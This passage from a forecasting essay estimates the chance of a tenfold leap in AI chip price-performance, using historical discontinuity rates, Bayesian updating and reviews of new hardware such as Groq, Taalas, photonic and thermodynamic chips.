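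This matches the rate from the 38 trends, but the match depends on the assumed third, for which there is a little evidence. One of the researchers who studied the 38 trends pointed out that their team had examined eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as big jumps, and the team had found large, robust jumps in three.

Sempere's average also leaves out the years that other technologies went without a big jump. A hazard rate should divide the number of jumps by all the years in which one could have happened. His 11 waiting times add up to 969 years. If the 38 technologies with no big jump have existed for an average of 150 years, they add another 5,700. That gives 11 big jumps in about 6,700 years, or 0.16% a year, before any test of robustness.

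The sample has other weaknesses. Sempere relied on his own judgement, and he suspected someone interested in discontinuities would find too many. The list also mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it could easily have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. When Sempere checked, broad and narrow entries had the same share of big jumps, but broad ones had more medium-sized jumps.

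The transistor is the only big jump on the list that comes from computing hardware, and it is a doubtful one. One critic noted that the type of transistor used in modern chips was at first slower and less reliable than the type it replaced, and that computing per dollar kept growing at about its previous rate.

### The problem of hindsight

A commenter on Sempere's work objected that researchers can make anything look continuous if they search enough archives and try enough variables. Even coronavirus cases follow a smooth curve. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as large European ships would have been for the Aztecs.

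The 38 trends partly support this objection. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits earlier warships better. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that nobody would have chosen the unusual curve for optical fibre before seeing the data.

Sempere replied that he had not explained any jumps away. For example, he counted radar, even though it improved slightly over many versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and because radar made German submarines much less effective. He argued that if he had overlooked other jumps, the true share would be higher than 24%.

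His reply addresses the risk of counting too few jumps but not his own worry about counting too many. A forecaster of AI hardware can reduce both risks by choosing the measure, the trend and how large a jump must be to count before the new hardware arrives.

### Why these rates don't transfer to AI chips

A tenfold leap in AI chips would not count as even a moderate discontinuity by the standard applied to the 38 trends, because it equals less than seven years of progress at the working trend. The table shows how the same leap would be classified on slower trends.

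| Trend | Growth a year | Years of progress in a tenfold leap | Gain needed for a ten-year jump | Gain needed for a hundred-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar before the Second World War | 1.006 times | 385 | 1.06 times | 1.8 times |
| American milk production | 1.02 times | 116 | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| Telecommunications when fibre arrived | 1.11 times | 22 | 2.8 times | 34,000 times |
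| AI chips, working trend | 1.4 times | 6.8 | 29 times | 410 trillion times |

A hundred-year jump in AI price-performance would be a gain of 410 trillion times, which is hardly conceivable. A search for jumps of that size among AI chips would find none, even if the industry had made many tenfold leaps. We therefore can't use the rate of 0.1% a year to estimate how often tenfold leaps happen on a trend this fast.

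The ten large events are also a poor fit if we compare jumps by size and ignore the speed of the trend. The Pyramid of Djoser was 4.8 times as tall as earlier structures, the Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as earlier ships, the first transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as a liner, and the superconductor of 1987 worked at 2.7 times the previous temperature. These gains were all less than tenfold, so counting them makes tenfold leaps look too common. But the hundred-year threshold also leaves out tenfold leaps on fast trends, which makes such leaps look too rare. We don't know which error is larger.

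Faster-improving technologies are more volatile, which is a reason to expect more tenfold leaps in AI chips, but the error bars for 2036 already account for that volatility.

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year probability

If the hazard rate is h each year, the chance of no breakthrough in n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is:

**probability = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ**

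| Basis for the rate | Hazard rate | Probability over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends, and Sempere overall | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sempere's big jumps, divided by all the years at risk | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Sempere, technologies that have a big jump | 1% | 9.6% |
| Twice that rate | 2% | 18% |

The formula assumes the same hazard rate every year. For new hardware, the rate may start near zero, because a device still in the laboratory at the end of 2026 is unlikely to be on sale by 2029. With no chance of a breakthrough in the first three years and a 1% chance in each of the next seven, the ten-year probability falls from 9.6% to 6.8%.

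A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should average the probabilities implied by each plausible rate. For example, giving equal weight to hazard rates of 0.1% and 2% produces a ten-year probability of about 9.6%, nearly all of it from the higher rate. Even modest confidence in a high rate therefore affects the forecast more than the exact value of a low one.

Sempere made a similar adjustment when he applied his results to AI. He put the chance that AI would ever have a large, robust discontinuity at about 30%, with a hazard rate of 2% a year if it did. Together these imply a 5.5% chance over ten years. He based the adjustment on his forecasting experience and expected to revise it with more thought. The estimate concerns AI as a whole, so it is only a loose guide to chip prices.

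### Reasons to raise the rate

Spending on AI hardware is at a record level, and a sudden increase in funding may have contributed to at least one of the ten large jumps. Grace notes that developing the first nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

However, most of the money in AI today buys chips of existing kinds. Investment can also bring progress forward without adding to it in the long run. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suggests that the investment boom of the late 1990s may explain both.

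AI-assisted chip design is a stronger reason to raise the estimated rate, because it lets companies try more designs. For example, chip designers must adapt a library of small standard circuits to each new manufacturing process. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that this used to take eight people at Nvidia about ten months, but that the company's AI tool, NVCell, now does it overnight on one GPU. He said the tool's circuits match or beat the human designs on size, power and delay. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks.

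The start-up Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to automate the full process. Its founders built AlphaChip, a chip-design system, at Google DeepMind. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch for its design platform. Ricursive hopes that faster design will make many more kinds of specialised chip worth building. If so, the number of attempts at a breakthrough would rise, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

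Results from the second half of 2026 show larger savings in time than gains in performance. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, went from design to a final layout ready for manufacture in nine months, which Tom's Hardware called extremely fast. OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up the work, though it is unclear how much time they saved. According to the developer site Tenten, engineering samples of the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the commercial systems in the test. If the gain per dollar were the same, it would equal one to two years of progress.

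OpenAI has since used its models to improve circuits in Jalapeño and in chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a 14% gain on a combined measure of power, performance and area, and says a year of development was done in less than five months. A 14% gain in price-performance would equal about five months of ordinary progress.

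Start-ups report bigger gains, but not yet from manufactured chips. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, describes a processor called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, an existing type of simple processor that carries out instructions in sequence. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the advantage was 3.83 times. Because the comparison was with such a simple design, these results give little indication of how Frostbite would compare with the best AI chips.

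In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an AI accelerator in under two weeks from a specification written by two human architects. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, the kind engineers use to test circuits before manufacturing them.

AI agents also still fail at most hard design tasks. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent scored only 16.6% on a new benchmark, which its makers made difficult on purpose. That score could rise quickly, as scores on other AI benchmarks have. If AI systems take over most hardware research within the decade, the hazard rate in the 2030s could be several times what it is now.

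### Reasons to lower the rate

Engineers have been looking for cheaper ways to compute for about eighty years, and the rewards have long been enormous, so they have probably already found most of the easy large gains. One researcher made this argument to Sempere about AI, adding that many past jumps based on new physics, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight, were probably foreseeable. If so, a breakthrough is less likely when nobody can point to a likely source. But the researcher allowed that those jumps could seem foreseeable only in hindsight. AI may also help engineers find designs that people never had time to try.

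Manufacturing is a more definite constraint, because a replacement for silicon designed with AI would still need new factories. Even a chip that uses existing processes, as tensor cores did, may take a year or two to make, test and mass-produce.

A large jump in this measure is hard to achieve because it averages over all spending by buyers. If half of that spending goes to a new chip and half to chips that are on trend, the new chip must be 19 times better per dollar to raise the average tenfold. Its maker would also have to pass the savings on. A company with a much better chip and no close competitor could charge a much higher price for it, and buyers would then see little of the gain until rivals caught up.

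### A working value of 1% a year

A hazard rate of 1% a year is a reasonable working value for a tenfold leap, though a high one. It is ten times the overall rate in both investigations. It also equals the rate Sempere found among the minority of technologies that have a big jump at some point, so using it assumes that AI hardware is one of them.

Computing's own history suggests a similar number, but only if we count a gain that was too gradual to meet the definition of a leap. Since electronic computers arrived about eighty years ago, the clearest case of price-performance pulling more than tenfold ahead of its trend is the decade after 1985. One case in about eighty years is a rate of 1.25% a year.

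If we exclude it, we have no cases in eighty years, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for such records, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it, which gives 1 in 82, or 1.2% a year. The rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it tends to overestimate how often rare events occur. Both estimates are therefore probably too high.

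A rate of 1% a year implies a ten-year probability of 9.6%. A forecaster who gives little weight to AI-assisted design could reasonably use 0.3% a year, which implies 3%. One who expects AI to do most hardware research by the early 2030s might use 1% a year until the end of 2031 and 3% a year after that, which implies 18%. The choice depends mainly on how soon AI-designed chips reach production and how much more they deliver per dollar. The first evidence should come from chips such as Jalapeño once companies use them at scale.

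## Judging the new kinds of hardware already in view

Several candidates for a hardware breakthrough already exist as products or prototypes, so a forecaster can examine them one by one. A hazard rate of 1% a year treats all possible breakthroughs alike. Some makers claim gains of a hundredfold or more over GPUs, but outside tests of complete systems have found much smaller gains, mostly in speed and rarely in cost.

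### Five questions to ask of a candidate

1. What physical limit does it relax? A new chip can beat GPUs by a wide margin only if it avoids something that costs them a lot of time, energy or money.
2. What has anyone measured on a whole system? The test should include memory, links, cooling and any helper chips, and the system should run a model that people use, at a normal load.
3. Can factories make it in large numbers? A design that existing factories can print has a great advantage over one that needs new materials or machines.
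4. Does existing software run on it? If not, developers have to rewrite their programs or even redesign their models.
5. How long will it take to reach buyers? At the working trend, ordinary chips become more than five times better per dollar in five years.

The energy needed to move data is usually the most important limit on AI chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical figures. One 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from DRAM takes about 5. Reading a whole 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. GPUs compensate by using each number many times after reading it.

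How much a chip can reuse the weights it reads from memory depends on what the model is doing. A language model processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt together, so the chip's calculating speed is the limit. It writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. Memory speed then becomes the limit, unless the chip serves many users at once and uses each reading for all of them. Most new designs try to speed up the writing stage, and they tend to look best in tests with few users.

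### How much room silicon has left

A candidate has to beat future silicon chips, so we need to know how far those can improve. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases information all the time. For example, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that when an AND gate outputs 0, the exact inputs can't be determined from the output. Today's gates use at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, more than 30,000 times Landauer's limit.

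CMOS cannot close that whole gap. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum just to hold a bit reliably, and the chip also has to charge its wires. Ho and colleagues add up the two costs:

**energy per FLOP = Q × S + C × L × N × V²**

The first term is the energy per transistor switch (Q) times the number of switches per FLOP (S). The second is the energy used to charge wires, which depends on their capacitance per unit length (C), their average length (L), the number charged per FLOP (N) and the voltage (V).

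Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew thousands of combinations at random. Their central estimate was a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. They put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, chips would make the 200-fold improvement needed to reach the ceiling around 2038, or between 2034 and 2043 across the full range. To stay on this trend through the end of 2036, they would need about 110 times the H100's efficiency. If we treat the simulated ceilings as lognormally distributed, there is about a 35% chance that the ceiling is lower than that.

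Other estimates differ widely. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limit, which chips would reach around 2030 at the same rate. That figure concerns the energy used by the devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for circuits with fewer transistors. They calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock cycle, although a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates a gain of about 100 times within the current paradigm and about a million times if chips approached Landauer's limit.

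Price-performance can keep improving even if energy efficiency reaches a limit. Electricity makes up only 5 to 10% of a data centre's costs, according to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical essay on the future of chips, so even free electricity would cut the total bill by at most a tenth. The running question covers only hardware spending, so a more efficient chip changes the answer only if it delivers more calculations per dollar of hardware. It often does, because heat limits how fast a chip can run, but a hundredfold gain in efficiency could easily bring a much smaller gain in price-performance.

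### Digital chips with a different layout

A GPU keeps a model's weights in stacks of DRAM next to the processor. Groq and Cerebras instead use SRAM, a faster memory built into the chip. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit, so the chip holds less data. The Groq chip in a 2026 comparison reads its memory 24 times as fast as an H100 but holds about 1/350 as much data. Cerebras gets more room by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer.

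That comparison is the best independent evidence on these designs. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of AI hardware, taking their own measurements where they could. Groq's chip was 300 times as fast as an H100 at one simple operation, the reciprocal of a square root, and 14 times as fast at a small matrix multiplication. On a complete model with 8 billion parameters and few users, Groq's service produced tokens only 3.3 times as fast, and a Cerebras machine 4.4 times as fast.

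Larger models reduce the advantage further. A model with 70 billion parameters needs between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the hardware, and Groq's chip has the least memory of the eight. When Golden and colleagues modelled the time chips spend communicating, Groq was no longer among the best options for writing answers. Cerebras did best with few users, but GPUs and Google's TPU caught up as the number of users grew.

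Neither design makes raw calculation much cheaper. Cerebras offers about the same peak speed per square millimetre of silicon as an H100, and Groq offers about a ninth as much. A shift in spending from GPUs to chips like Groq's could therefore lower the average in the running question, even though users would get faster answers. Cerebras's machine also draws 80% of its maximum power when idle, and it has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

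Software was the worst obstacle. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half to get a Llama model working on nine Groq racks, and even then the racks ran only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand. AI is making this easier. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and coding models brought three unplanned models to high performance on its new chip within two months.

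Nvidia licensed Groq's design in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and the resulting Groq 3 LPX entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, one rack running Google's Gemma 4 31B with a very long prompt produced 3,400 tokens a second, almost four times as many as the next-fastest system, from Cerebras (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens*). But a rack of 256 chips holds only 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. The price was unknown, so we can't tell from this result how performance per dollar changed.

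The start-up Taalas goes furthest, building a model's weights into the chip's transistors so that the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at nearly 17,000 tokens a second. The company claims this is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The comparison implies the H200 produces about 230 tokens a second, which looks like the speed for a single user. A GPU normally serves many users at once, so the gap in total output is probably far smaller.

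A Taalas chip can run only the model it was built for. The company reduces the cost of a replacement chip by changing only two of its more than 100 layers, and says it can prepare a new design for the factory in about two months. The chips could suit a small model that stays in use for years. They suit frontier models less well because developers replace those often, and they have far more than the roughly 20 billion parameters planned for the second chip. AMD, which agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, intends to use Taalas chips alongside GPUs.

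OpenAI's Jalapeño shows how much a headline figure can depend on the test conditions. In the company's own test with DeepSeek R1, the chip did 1.7 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB300 when each ran at its most productive setting. At the fastest response speed the Nvidia system could reach, Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per watt. The Nvidia system was producing only 1% of its best output at that speed, so most of the 104-fold difference comes from testing Nvidia's system under its worst conditions. OpenAI also calculated the results from the chips' rated power, which leaves out the rest of the system. InferenceX, the public benchmark OpenAI used, labels measured energy separately and withholds unreliable readings, according to SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*.

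Cost per token is a better guide to price-performance. SemiAnalysis estimates that, at 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Google's Ironwood TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300. After more than a decade of development, the TPU, the most successful alternative to the GPU, is therefore cheaper per token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, equivalent to between seven and fifteen months of progress.

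### Computing inside memory

Another way to avoid moving data is to calculate where the data is stored. In an analog version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies each input as a voltage, and the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so one step performs a whole column of multiplications and additions.

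The physics is simple, but small errors are hard to avoid. Temperature, interference and differences between cells change the current slightly, and the errors accumulate from one layer of a network to the next. The chip also has to convert each result back into digital form, which uses up part of the energy saved. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* says most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic. It describes as more promising the placement of small digital arithmetic circuits among the memory cells, which avoids the errors, but leaves open whether this would make memory bandwidth cheaper.

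Neuromorphic chips, which imitate how brain cells communicate in brief spikes, often use the same kinds of memory. Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 of these chips to emulate up to 1.15 billion neurons, according to *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of expert expectations by the Geneva foundation GESDA. But the number of neurons doesn't measure useful AI work. According to the survey, neuromorphic systems still perform significantly worse than deep learning, partly because they lack efficient training methods.

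These chips also face a market shaped by GPUs. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, argue that the AI methods that succeed are those that make the best use of the available hardware. A physical system is less efficient when engineers force it to do mathematics that doesn't match its natural behavior. Today's models were developed on GPUs, so an analog chip is at a disadvantage when it runs them, and few developers will design models for a chip that hardly anyone owns. Developing hardware at the scale of mainstream AI costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so radical experiments are rare.

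Digital computing in memory could affect prices within ten years, because it needs no new physics and existing factories can make some versions. Analog chips are more likely to be used first in sensors and small robots, where low power matters more than exact results.

### Photonic processors

A photonic processor represents numbers as properties of light, such as brightness. Components multiply the numbers by dimming the light by set amounts, and detectors add up the light that arrives. Beams of different colours can pass through the same component at once, so it can do several calculations in parallel. Using light also avoids the energy needed to charge long wires.

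The most complete test so far is of Lightmatter's photonic processor, which ran several standard neural networks, including the language model BERT, without modification and almost as accurately as a 32-bit digital computer. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 GPU of 2022. The comparison is approximate because the two chips use different 16-bit formats, but the photonic processor had no efficiency advantage over the older GPU.

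The package contained 50 billion transistors as well as a million photonic components, because electronics still had to control the light and store the data. Precision is also a problem, because the energy use of photonic computing rises exponentially with the number of digits, though AI's move to 4-bit numbers helps. Size is harder to change, because photonic components have to be about as large as the wavelength of the light, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The sceptical essay still calls optics the most promising contender, because a component that costs ten times as much might carry a hundred times as much information.

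Lightmatter has announced that it is now "fully committed" to connecting chips. According to the essay, other optical computing start-ups have made the same move in recent years. This is evidence against photonic processors, since these companies knew the technology well and judged that optical links would sell sooner. The links could still make AI hardware more productive, because chips in large systems spend a lot of time waiting for data. They might also give manufacturers practice making photonic parts cheaply.

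News reports can blur the difference between optical links and optical processors. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, July 2026) reported that researchers at Peking University had made AI run over 100 times as fast with a ninth of the usual computing resources. The team had used light to connect ordinary reprogrammable electronic chips, which still did the calculations. The result may be valuable, but it doesn't show that an optical chip can outperform a GPU at calculation.

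In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT showed a photonic processor that replaces part of a language model's attention step with a mathematical operation performed with light, while an AMD GPU does the rest. In Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the company describes the energy and cost savings as potential. It plans to sell complete systems in the second half of 2027.

### Reversible, superconducting and thermodynamic computing

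Reversible computing is the only way past Landauer's limit. A reversible (or adiabatic) circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it never has to erase a bit. It also moves charge gradually, which recovers most of the stored energy that an ordinary transistor turns into heat by discharging quickly.

A reversible circuit loses less energy when charge moves through it more slowly, so an efficient reversible chip does fewer calculations per second. Buyers would need more chips for the same work. Since hardware costs much more than electricity, a reversible computer could use a tenth of the energy and still give worse price-performance. It would make more sense where power or cooling is very scarce, such as in space.

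Superconducting circuits switch extremely fast, but they have to stay near absolute zero. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin. The circuits must therefore be at least 74 times as efficient as silicon before they save any energy, and the threshold is much higher with real refrigerators. IBM's abandoned superconducting computer is still a reason for caution, because the memory problem and the competition from improving silicon both remain.

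Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. The start-up Extropic builds circuits called p-bits, which flip between 0 and 1 with odds that depend on their neighbours. Averaging many flips gives the numbers a neural network needs. Extropic's Z1 chip uses CMOS circuits at very low voltage, so existing factories should be able to make it. But each p-bit connects to only 16 others, so developers have to design models around that pattern.

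Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. The figure is an estimate for a system in which conventional reprogrammable chips do the operations that the Z1 chip can't. *Extropic Z1*, a review by the software company MindStudio, says those conventional chips use over 95% of the system's energy, and that the models need about ten times as much computation to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If the 95% figure is right, making Z1 itself more efficient would barely reduce the system's energy use. According to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*, early access to the first cards is due in 2027.

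A second start-up, Normal Computing, claims up to 1,000 times lower energy use for its thermodynamic chip CN101 on selected tasks. It made the claim when it sent the design to the factory, before anyone could test a finished chip. The British research agency ARIA presented the chip in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) as part of its search for far more efficient computers. Neither company's figure measures how much computing a dollar of hardware would buy.

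### From the laboratory to mass production

The time a candidate needs depends mainly on whether it requires a new way of making chips.

| Technology | Starting point | First large-scale use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | First printed images, 1986 | TSMC's high-volume production, 2019 | 33 years |
| FinFET transistor | Hitachi's forerunner, 1989 | Intel's mass production, 2011 | 22 years |
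| Gate-all-around transistor | Toshiba's forerunner, 1988 | Samsung's mass production, 2022 | 34 years |
| Google's first TPU | Start of the design project, 2013 | Google's data centres, 2015 | About 15 months |

Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints finer circuits with very short-wavelength light. Air and glass absorb that light, so engineers had to build a vacuum system with very smooth mirrors and a light source bright enough for factory use. The FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor control current better by wrapping the transistor's gate around its channel. Low demand also delayed them, because manufacturers had little reason to adopt them while ordinary transistors could still shrink. With today's spending on AI, a similar invention might arrive sooner. However, the table includes only technologies that succeeded.

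Google's TPU was a new arrangement of ordinary transistors. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that it processed neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU, with 80 times the energy efficiency. A new arrangement can bring a large gain quickly when the existing hardware suits the task badly. Such a gain is less likely now that GPUs have circuits designed for neural networks.

*'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reported that AI helped OpenAI develop Jalapeño in half the usual time. AI can do much less to speed up factory construction and reliability testing.

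### What could arrive in 3, 10 and 20 years

Any hardware surprise by the end of 2029 will almost certainly come from digital chips that existing factories can make. Three years is enough time for about two rounds of design at the pace of the first TPU. Groq 3, Taalas and Jalapeño could make some kinds of AI use several times cheaper or faster, and optical links could raise the output of large systems. A tenfold gain for the average dollar spent is very unlikely, since no whole-system test has shown one and much of the spending will still go to GPUs.

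By the end of 2036, chips that already work and need only modest changes in manufacturing could matter too. These include digital computing in memory, photonic helper chips and perhaps thermodynamic chips. If a new device needs 22 to 34 years to reach mass production, one that gets there in 2036 must have been first demonstrated between 2002 and 2014. Photonic and analog computing are old enough, but they would also have to win a large share of the market before the end of 2036, so a first product in 2034 would be too late.

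GESDA's expert survey is more optimistic. It forecasts that photonic hardware will become a mainstream AI technology within five years, but a general-purpose technology only within 25. People who work on a technology tend to expect it to succeed, and Lightmatter's retreat from processors counts against the five-year forecast.

Twenty years is enough time to replace the silicon transistor, or to adopt reversible or superconducting computers if someone solves their cost problems. A better transistor might still improve efficiency only modestly, because the wires use so much of the energy. Lightmatter, admittedly a competitor, argues that for this reason chips with carbon nanotube transistors might be only twice as efficient as silicon ones. New devices should get much more weight in a forecast to 2046 than in one to 2036.

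### One trend line or several

The sceptical essay argues mainly that many people have tried to replace silicon and nobody has succeeded, despite enormous rewards. For example, the industry has twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing chips. The essay's author expects conventional chipmaking to win for the foreseeable future and computing costs to level off in perhaps 30 years. A reader replied that this reasoning would rule out every invention before it happened. The reply is fair, but a long record of failure should still lower the probability of success in any given year.

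A specialised replacement for silicon is also easier to sell now than it was in IBM's day, because a few companies buy AI chips by the hundred thousand.

The opposite view is that hardware is diverging so fast that a single trend line no longer describes it. Groq's chips have no external DRAM, so a chart of DRAM speed leaves them out. What counts as an operation also varies between chips, and well-run systems typically achieve only 35 to 50% of their peak speed. On this view, a forecaster should track each architecture separately and record what limits its design, manufacture and use. For Cerebras, that might be the supply of wafer-sized chips, and for Groq the cost of SRAM. The forecaster would then estimate the effect of removing each obstacle.

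Both views are partly right. The architectures Peake lists as having reached real deployment are GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's similar chips, and those from Cerebras and Groq. Their layouts differ greatly, but all are digital silicon. So far, hardware has diversified within CMOS, while alternatives to CMOS have seen little use.

Tracking each architecture helps show where a surprise might come from, but it is a poor basis for the central forecast. Most of these products have only a few years of data. With three yearly changes instead of twelve, the random-walk formula gives a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 320 either way, compared with a factor of 10 for the combined trend. Buyers can also switch to whichever chip is best, so the average across all spending is steadier than the trend for any one design.

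The running question should therefore keep its single trend, weighted by spending. A forecaster can use the separate records to adjust the probability of a breakthrough and follow cost per token alongside peak speed. If the two diverge, peak speed per dollar no longer measures what buyers care about.

### Updating on an announcement

Suppose a start-up announces a chip with 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. How much should that raise the probability that its technology will produce a tenfold leap in price-performance by the end of 2036? Spreading the previous section's 9.6% over ten equally promising candidates gives each about 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

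**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the leap is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)**

A company with a real breakthrough would make such a claim perhaps 90% of the time. But companies without one often make similar claims. Extropic, Normal Computing and Taalas have all done so, and none has yet shown a tenfold gain in price-performance. If 30% of the candidates that will fail make such a claim, the announcement triples the odds of a breakthrough from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, which raises the probability from 1% to about 3%.

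Now suppose that an independent group runs a large model on the complete system at normal load and finds that tokens cost a tenth as much as on the best GPU or TPU. We might expect that result from half of the technologies that will succeed and only 1% of those that will fail. The result would then multiply the odds of success by 50, raising the probability from 1% to 34%. If 5% of the technologies that will fail would produce the same result, because of flawed tests or later manufacturing problems, the probability rises only to 9%.

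The forecaster shouldn't multiply by three for the claim and then by 50 for the test. A company whose chip passed the test would almost certainly have made the claim, so the claim adds almost no evidence once the test result is known.

Most tests give weaker results. Suppose the group finds a threefold gain, much like the speed gain Golden and colleagues found for Groq. If that result is three times as likely for a technology that will fail as for one that will succeed, it cancels the announcement's effect and returns the probability to 1%.

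These likelihoods are judgements, and a forecaster with better data on past announcements should replace them. With these numbers, the announcement raises the chance that at least one of the ten candidates will produce a leap from 9.6% to 11%, while the successful test raises it to 39%. A forecaster who already expected about three in ten candidates to make such claims should not make even the smaller increase, because the probability for each candidate that makes no claim falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which leaves the overall probability about where it started.

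### Signs that should change the forecast

As of December 2026, the evidence on these candidates gives no reason to move the hazard rate from 1% a year. The following events should raise it:

- An independent test at normal load finds that a new chip produces tokens at a third of the cost of the best GPU or TPU, or less.
- A leading developer trains a frontier model on a new kind of hardware. Groq's, Taalas's and OpenAI's chips are all designed to run finished models.
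- Large customers place repeat orders, and the new hardware passes about 5% of spending on AI chips.
- A major chip manufacturer offers photonic or in-memory computing as a standard process that any designer can use.
- AI tools move a large model to an unfamiliar chip in days instead of months, which would remove much of the GPU's advantage in software.

Other events should lower it:

- Extropic or Q.ANT misses its 2027 date, or delivers hardware whose whole-system results fall far short of its claims.
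- More start-ups give up their processors to sell links or other components.
- A technology goes several years without an independent test, even though its maker has working chips.

If the efficiency of ordinary AI chips grows much more slowly than 40% a year for several years, the forecaster should lower the trend forecast itself. Slower progress in ordinary chips would make it easier for new kinds of hardware to outperform them, but it would not make any of that hardware ready sooner.

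## Working out what a breakthrough would add to AI progress

A component that is a hundred times better than the one it replaces could easily bring AI forward by less than a year. The component is only one part of a system, factories and data centres take time to adopt it, and its maker may keep some of the saving. We then have to compare whatever gain reaches AI developers with a compute trend that is already steep. This section works through these steps for an invention that makes a component 100 times cheaper, when that component accounts for 60% of the cost of AI computing.

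### From a component to a system

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain for a whole system when only part of it improves. Let the original cost of some work be 1, and suppose that a fraction p of that cost falls by a factor of s. The improved part now costs p/s, and the rest still costs 1 − p. The gain is the old cost divided by the new one:

**gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)**

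In the example, the new cost is 0.4 + 0.006, or 0.406 of the original, so the system improves by a factor of only about 2.5. Making the component free would add little to that gain, because the other 40% of the cost would remain. A tenfold gain for the system is possible only if the improved part makes up at least 90% of the original cost.

The formula also works for time, but only if the system does one thing after another. AI chips can calculate and move data simultaneously, and when they do, the slower activity determines the total time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running a language model with a trillion weights, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With B users at once, the calculations for a batch take 1.5 × B milliseconds, and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

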